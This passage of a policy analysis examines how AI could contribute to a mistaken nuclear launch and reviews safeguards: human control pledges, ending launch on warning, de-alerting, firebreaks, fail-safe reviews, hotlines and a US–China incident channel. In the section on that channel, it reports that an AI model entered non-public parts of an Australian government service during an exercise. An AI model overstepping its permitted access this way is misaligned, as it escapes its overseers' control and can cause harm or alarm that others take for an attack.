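The exact wording of any ban has mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A company that signed such a contract could not refuse a nuclear use that the law allowed. The Senate committee's ban would prohibit leaving the decision to launch to a machine, but using a model to advise the president to launch would remain lawful.

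### Why nuclear-armed states did not support a UN resolution

The UN General Assembly addressed the subject directly for the first time in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all of NC3, including the parts that use AI. This goes further than any promise in the table because it covers the sensors and networks as well as the actions people take with them. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice and ensure that no system would "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

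No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report some of these states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan, by contrast, objected that the resolution did not cover risks outside NC3.

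The three Western governments are right about the text, which mentions only AI's benefits for disarmament. But this seems a weak reason to oppose a demand so close to what they had promised three years earlier. Mennesson and Harjani offer a more convincing explanation, suggesting that nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid new expectations about their behaviour. If a government published how it kept human control, outsiders could judge its conduct against what it had published.

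The United States also warned against "a global governance regime" for AI when explaining why it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not vote against the general resolution, so their objection was to the nuclear text in particular. None of these votes shows that a government wants to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

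### A mistaken launch that would break no promise

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan, a satellite gives a false warning of missiles heading for the United States. Software matches the signal with a faint radar track, and another program summarises intelligence that seems to show Chinese preparations for an attack. Four minutes after the supposed launch, warning officers report high confidence in an attack. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on three responses ranked by a decision-support system. At minute 17 the president chooses the top-ranked one, and launch crews turn their keys.

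Because people assessed the warning, gave the briefing, made the decision and fired the missiles, the United States would have kept the promise Biden made with Xi and, on a literal reading, its broader promise of 2022. But everyone in the chain acted on the same false information, and nobody had time to find out where it came from.

Shanahan worries more about AI giving leaders false confidence in their information than about automated launch, which he considers well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He thinks the international consensus on human control draws attention away from this harder problem. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Errors can also start outside nuclear systems, because many conventional sensors and networks feed information into nuclear decisions. A mistake in one program can spread to others,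 and leaders may not know that AI helped shape what they see.

He also considers language models an underestimated and more immediate risk. An analyst might use one for a report unrelated to nuclear weapons, and another analyst might quote that report in a nuclear assessment without mentioning the model. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 apparently spread in a similar way, although it did not reach a nuclear decision.

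Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Five months later, experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that some NC3 components already contained AI. Shanahan's argument is mainly about software outside the formal system, so it does not depend on who is right.

### What a human veto still achieves

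Requiring a person to authorise any launch prevents some unintended ones, because a software fault or a hacker can then cause one only by misleading someone or producing a false order. The requirement also rules out a fully automatic Dead Hand. The Arms Control Association calls pledges to keep a human in control meaningful first steps, but warns that they do not fully address the other risks.

A human veto prevents launches on false warnings only when the person uses it. An automatic system would launch on every false warning that reached the last stage. If a leader accepts one in three of them, the average that Barrett and colleagues used for calm times, the veto prevents two launches out of three. In a crisis the same leader might accept nine out of ten, and the veto would prevent only one launch in ten. Engineers could also undo the benefit by relying on a person to catch false warnings.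 If they let three times as many through, a leader who accepted one in three would launch as often as the automatic system had before.

A veto does nothing to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the order would be under human control from start to finish.

Su and colleagues describe the human-in-the-loop principle as narrow, and suggest that governments have settled on it because it reduces the chance of a misunderstanding without requiring them to change their weapons or strategies. They expect any agreement in the next few years to be similarly narrow, because nuclear-armed states would probably reject anything more demanding.

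### What effective control would need

A person can stop a mistaken launch only if they have time to discover the mistake. In their 2022 paper, the three Western governments promised human control and also procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Seven minutes is hardly enough time to check a briefing that relies on ten software outputs. If an officer needed two minutes to trace each output to the original data, the officer could check only three before the president had to decide. Ten officers could check them all, but only if somebody had assigned them beforehand. Faster software would help only if it left the president more time to decide.

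The people checking also need evidence that has not passed through the same software. In June 1980 the officers at the command posts could look at direct sensor readings. If a modern system showed only its combined assessment, officers today would have nothing to compare it with. Shanahan proposes that officials study in advance how AI in other systems could influence nuclear decisions, and share the results with senior leaders. At a minimum, he wants them to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. An officer could then tell the president that two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same model.

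The system must also show how uncertain its results are. A ranked list of options can hide this uncertainty even if every option is reasonable. Suppose the software gives a nuclear strike a score of 51 and waiting a score of 49. The list puts the strike first, and a president in a hurry may not learn how close the scores were or which assumption, if changed, would reverse the order. A useful display would include the scores, the missing evidence and the most likely innocent explanation for the signal.

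Training matters because people can trust software too much or too little, and Su and colleagues point out that either mistake could affect the response to an incoming attack. The 2023 American declaration on military AI calls for training those who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it. For nuclear weapons, that would have to include the president and senior advisers. Exercises should sometimes give them wrong advice, since they cannot learn to detect errors from a system that is always right. Warning officers who no longer practise reading raw data may also be unable to do it when the software fails. Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills that troops need to keep.

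Finally, people must be free to refuse. For a president, this means waiting is a real option on the list and no missile leaves if nobody answers. This freedom is harder to give to officers. American launch crews cannot tell whether the warning behind an order was true, and two crews out of five can launch a squadron even if the others refuse. If crews could easily stop a launch, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate. It would be safer to protect refusal at the warning stage, where an officer can slow the process by reporting low confidence, without disobeying an order.

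### What another state could check

Arms inspectors usually look for physical evidence, such as missiles and factories, but software leaves much less of it. Su and colleagues write that AI does not necessarily change a weapon system's physical signature, so it is extremely difficult to tell whether a military is using it. It may be even harder to find out how much AI influenced a decision. They consider the access needed to verify this in nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between cooperating states.

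| Requirement | What another state could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Missile silos, submarines missing from port, declared alert policies | The deadline a leader would really face |
| Independent evidence | Separate satellites and radars | Whether one program interprets both |
| Visible uncertainty | Almost nothing | What the screens show |
| Training | Published manuals, exercises open to observers | How crews respond when the software is wrong |
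| Freedom to refuse | Laws and regulations | Whether anyone would dare |

Time is probably the easiest to judge from outside, because it depends partly on what weapons a country has and how it deploys them. Visible uncertainty is the hardest, because even if a government let foreign inspectors see its warning software, it could install a different version after they left. The inspectors would also have learned a lot about how to deceive the software.

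Su and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that build confidence without full inspection. All nuclear-armed states could first accept the general principle of human control. They could then identify the systems where AI worries them most and agree on limits for each, such as a promise that no missile warning would depend on one model alone. Rivals still could not confirm that a state had kept such a promise. But the promise would be more specific than "human control", so officials who installed a system that plainly broke it would find it harder to claim otherwise.

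A promise that a human will make the launch decision is believable without inspection, because most leaders don't want to let a machine decide. For the same reason, the promise may not change much. A promise to keep humans in control of the information behind that decision is harder to trust, because a government that relies more on software may be able to act faster than its rivals. Shanahan warns that merely believing a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A promise that can't be verified can do only a little to correct that belief.

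A country's own legislature and auditors could check much more than a foreign government could. The Senate committee's bill would require records of the data and logic that autonomous weapons and military AI use to select targets, and a register of their failures and near misses. Congress could ask for the same records for the software that informs nuclear decisions. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure such systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

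## Which other safeguards would make a mistaken launch less likely?

Governments could give people more time and better evidence to catch a mistake by changing how their nuclear forces operate, how they test software and how they communicate with rivals. Most of these ideas are older than modern AI.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, combines many of these safeguards. It calls on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launch on warning, strengthen crisis communications and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than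 200 people attended the July meeting at the Vatican that produced the declaration, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration is not binding on governments and does not define "reckless". Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called it a useful starting point, but thought its practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

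### Ending launch on warning

A government could plan to retaliate only after nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. A false warning might then put forces on alert but would not lead to a launch, because no warheads would land. A president could order this change without new equipment or a treaty. Even a ten-minute delay would help. By the formula in the Barrett model, it would cut the share of false submarine alarms still unexplained in a crisis from about 40% to about 2%.

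Defenders of launch on warning object that giving it up would give an enemy more reason to attack, because the enemy could expect to destroy the missiles in their silos. American submarines could still retaliate if orders reached them, so the United States would also have to protect its communications better. A country with nearly all its missiles on land could not rely on submarines in this way.

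In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans but keep the ability to do so. The Pentagon is now reviewing its nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", which means destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. Such strikes work best before the enemy fires, so relying on them less could ease the pressure to act early. Colby also reportedly wants more credible options for regional nuclear war, which could make escalation more likely in other ways.

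### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting goes further by making a quick launch physically impossible. Crews could open safety switches inside the silos, or remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, so that readying the missiles again would take hours or days. Unlike a change of plans, this would also hinder a hacker or a rogue crew.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 Minuteman missiles off alert. About a week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that 503 Soviet missiles would come off alert too. Neither waited for a treaty. The American missiles were already due for retirement, however, so the United States gave up little by taking them off alert. Britain has kept its submarines at several days' notice to fire since the 1990s.

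The main objection to de-alerting is that it could start a race to re-alert in a crisis. One government might put its missiles back on alert as a precaution, and its rival might notice and do the same. Whichever finished first could attack the other's missiles before they were ready. The Obama administration rejected de-alerting in 2010 partly for this reason.

The danger resembles the mobilisation race of 1914. By Van Evera's test, it would be serious only if a government could prepare in secret and gain a real advantage by finishing first. If both sides have submarines at sea, neither gains much by destroying some of the other's unready land missiles, and inspectors or cameras at the silos could make secret preparation harder. The objection is much stronger for two states that rely on land-based missiles.

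If a country ends launch on warning but keeps its missiles ready, it avoids a race to put them back on alert, because they never came off it. But a rival cannot verify the change, and a president could reverse it in a moment.

### Requiring a second person's consent

A rule could require a president to get the agreement of the vice-president or the defence secretary before launching. This could stop a rash order, or a launch on a false warning if the second person had doubts. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), participants at a Chicago meeting in July 2025 discussed two-person rules and longer decision times alongside human control of AI.

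The benefit of requiring a second person to approve a launch depends on whether that person judges independently. Suppose a president would act on one false warning in three. If the second person would also accept one in three, for unrelated reasons, both would accept only one in nine. But if both hear the same briefing and the second person agrees with the president nine times out of ten, the share of false warnings that lead to a launch falls only from 33% to 30%.

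The best-known American proposal is a bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2017. It would have stopped a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. But it exempted strikes ordered after the president had determined that an enemy had already launched, so it would not have stopped a president who believed a false warning. Congress has not passed the bill, and critics of such limits say they interfere with the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

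A rule that covered retaliation would face a stronger objection, because officers would have only minutes to reach a second person, and an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing either of the two people needed to authorise it. Congress could reduce these problems by naming several substitutes and letting the requirement lapse once nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. The rule would then slow launches on warning without blocking retaliation for a real attack. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases, as the president does, but outsiders do not know whether a launch needs their consent.

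### Firebreaks and separate warning channels

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) calls for "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a command system from taking steps towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to the systems that can launch weapons, so no fault or hacker could turn a warning directly into a launch. This separation would require few changes, since no state is known to have connected modern AI to its launch systems. But it would do little about a false warning that people believe and pass on.

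Firebreaks might achieve more in conventional war. Software could block a drone from striking a radar or command post that might serve nuclear forces unless a senior officer had approved the strike. This would delay strikes, and an enemy who learned which sites were protected this way could hide conventional weapons beside them.

Nobody has yet published a detailed design. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on the subject. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the association and a research group at Berkeley to draw up specific options. The partners plan to try these options in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the options would work there.

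Separate warning channels can expose a false warning, as direct sensor readings did in June 1980. For example, one team might assess radar data with simple fixed rules while another uses AI to assess satellite data, with neither seeing the other's conclusion before reaching its own.

A second channel needs its own equipment and staff, and requiring both channels to agree makes a real attack slightly easier to miss. If each channel detects 99% of real attacks, officers will confirm about 98%. A country with secure submarines can accept that, but one that depends on launching before the warheads land may not. The military also needs to decide in advance what to do when the channels disagree. Otherwise, officers in a crisis may believe the more frightening one.

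### Limiting where AI may be used

Kimball would also ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from revising those targets during a war. This would prevent a program from steering a president towards a strike that the program's designers never examined. Such a ban is hard to define, however, because software that finds missile launchers for a conventional campaign already performs much of the task of nuclear targeting.

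The American military seems to be moving the other way. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the current commander of STRATCOM, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to" its mission because they help to analyse vast amounts of data. This goes further than General Cotton's statement a year earlier, when STRATCOM still described adopting AI as an opportunity. Correll's statement does not establish that AI assesses missile warnings.

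### Finding faults before a crisis

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of everything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. Afterwards, the US Navy fitted its missile submarines with locks that crews could open only with a code sent from outside the submarine. Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022.

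The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article, argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The organisation therefore wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and other work that could shape what leaders believe in a crisis, as well as launch systems.

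The main difficulty with a review is getting frank findings and acting on them. Reviewers need access to some of a country's best-kept secrets, and their findings will probably stay secret too, which would leave outsiders unable to tell whether anyone fixed the problems. Sagan's history of American nuclear forces gives some reason to doubt that reviews will be frank or acted on.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes more specific tests. Assessors would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions and with realistic data. They would watch officers work with it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and they would attack the system to see how the software and its operators responded. A program that models ageing warheads would face lighter oversight than one that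 helps assess warnings.

STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments. AI specialists would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which brings together the Defense and Energy Departments.

The tests with operators would be especially useful because they could measure how readily officers believe a wrong answer. The framework would not require an estimate of the total probability of war, unlike the numerical risk limit that Saltini and Pan propose. But STRATCOM would be judging software that it wants to use, so an independent reviewer should check the results.

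### What hotlines have achieved

A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident or a limited action for the start of an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to give urgent messages to a telegraph runner. Their ambassador later recalled that they could only pray he would not stop on the way, according to Lawfare. In 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, which leaders later used during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

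In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft had taken off from a carrier in the Mediterranean. They were going to help the USS Liberty, an intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without an explanation, Soviet officers might have concluded that the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

A hotline helps less with a false missile warning. If a president called Moscow to ask whether missiles were on their way, Moscow would say no whether or not that was true. A call would be more useful if one side had fired a missile by accident and could say where it would land, because the other side could check the claim with its radars.

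There is no good measure of how often hotlines have prevented escalation. *Call Me Maybe: Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a brief investigation for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence that they work and noted that the most important pairs of rivals already have them. War on the Rocks credits the Soviet–American channels with a critical part in preventing escalation, but points out that Beijing rarely uses its links with Washington in a crisis. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

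### Sharing launch plans and warning data

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range land-based or submarine missiles. Advance notice can keep a test from being mistaken for an attack. It might have prevented the American alert of March 1980, which began with a Soviet training launch. Notices are easy to give, but they have to reach the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe the agreement.

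India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement. The agreement did not help in 2022, because India's stray missile was a cruise missile and nobody had planned to fire it.

Shared warning data could help a country whose satellites are poor or out of order. If Russian officers saw a suspicious signal, American data might show them that no missile had been launched. The two countries tried this around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado in case computers failed to handle the new date. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

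Both governments worried about revealing what their sensors could detect. Russia would also have had to trust data from the country it suspected of attacking. Officers would trust that data more easily if they had spent years comparing the two sets of data during calm periods.

### The new US–China channel

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, so this agreement is better established than the November understanding on military AI, which rests on Bessent's account. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

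The channel could help if an AI system did something its owners had not ordered and another country took it for an attack. OpenAI has reported that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government medical statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model entered a Chinese military network in the same way, officers in Beijing might think the United States was preparing for war. An immediate explanation could prevent this, provided Washington knew what had happened and Beijing believed the explanation.

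*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical incident for an attack.

Competition may also limit what the two sides will share. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their rivalry over AI makes ambitious joint action very difficult. No crisis has yet tested the channel, and China's record with older links suggests that getting an answer will be harder than setting up the channel.

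### Promises not to attack command systems

A promise not to attack NC3 would reduce the risk that a country mistakes a conventional strike or cyber operation for the start of a nuclear war. Parts of such a promise already exist. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and Russia must notify each other immediately if they detect interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. New START, their last major arms treaty, banned interference with the satellites that checked compliance, but it expired in February 2026.

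India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. There is no public evidence that either country broke the agreement during the fighting of May 2025. But the agreement covers sites such as reactors and fuel plants, so it would not clearly protect a military command post.

A ban on cyber operations would be hard to enforce, because a hacker who breaks in to spy can often use the same access for sabotage. It would also require the United States to give up some ways of stopping an enemy's missiles before launch. Many nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, and armies will not want to put all of them off limits in a war. States could more easily agree not to physically attack missile-warning satellites, because such an attack would be much easier to detect.

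### What Geneva decided about autonomous weapons

The November 2026 talks in Geneva took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the conference, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and finish a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

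American and Russian opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN arms conference instead told a group of experts to keep drafting rules until 2028 and to recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

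The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Rules for these weapons could reduce the risk of a "flash war", or of drones attacking a radar that also serves nuclear forces. The rules would not cover software that assesses a missile warning or recommends a nuclear strike to a president, because that software does not attack anything.

### What a state can do alone

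The table ranks the measures by how much they depend on other governments, starting with those a state can carry out alone.

| Rank | Measure | Whose agreement it needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail-safe reviews and AI tests | No other state's | Secrecy, and reluctance to act on bad results |
| 2 | Separate warning channels and firebreaks | No other state's | Cost, delay and a higher chance of missing an attack |
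| 3 | A second person's consent | No other state's, but probably the legislature's | Reaching that person within minutes |
| 4 | Ending launch on warning | No other state's | Fear of losing missiles in silos |
| 5 | Taking missiles off alert | None to begin, but safer if a rival follows | A race to put them back |
| 6 | Launch notices and hotlines | A rival's, for regular exchanges | Messages that nobody passes on or answers |
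| 7 | Shared warning data | A rival's | Distrust of the data |
| 8 | Promises not to attack NC3 | Every likely enemy's | Verification, and shared conventional systems |
| 9 | A treaty limiting AI in NC3 | All nuclear-armed states' | Verification, and opposition from those states |

For a country with secure submarines, ending launch on warning would probably prevent more mistaken launches than any of the other top measures. It works against any false warning, including one caused by an AI error that no reviewer had thought to test for. But it would not stop a conventional war from escalating, so the measures that need a rival's cooperation still matter.

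A country with a few vulnerable missiles might reasonably start by hiding them better or protecting its command posts, so that it could give up launch on warning more safely. Meanwhile, it could review its software and notify its neighbours before a test.
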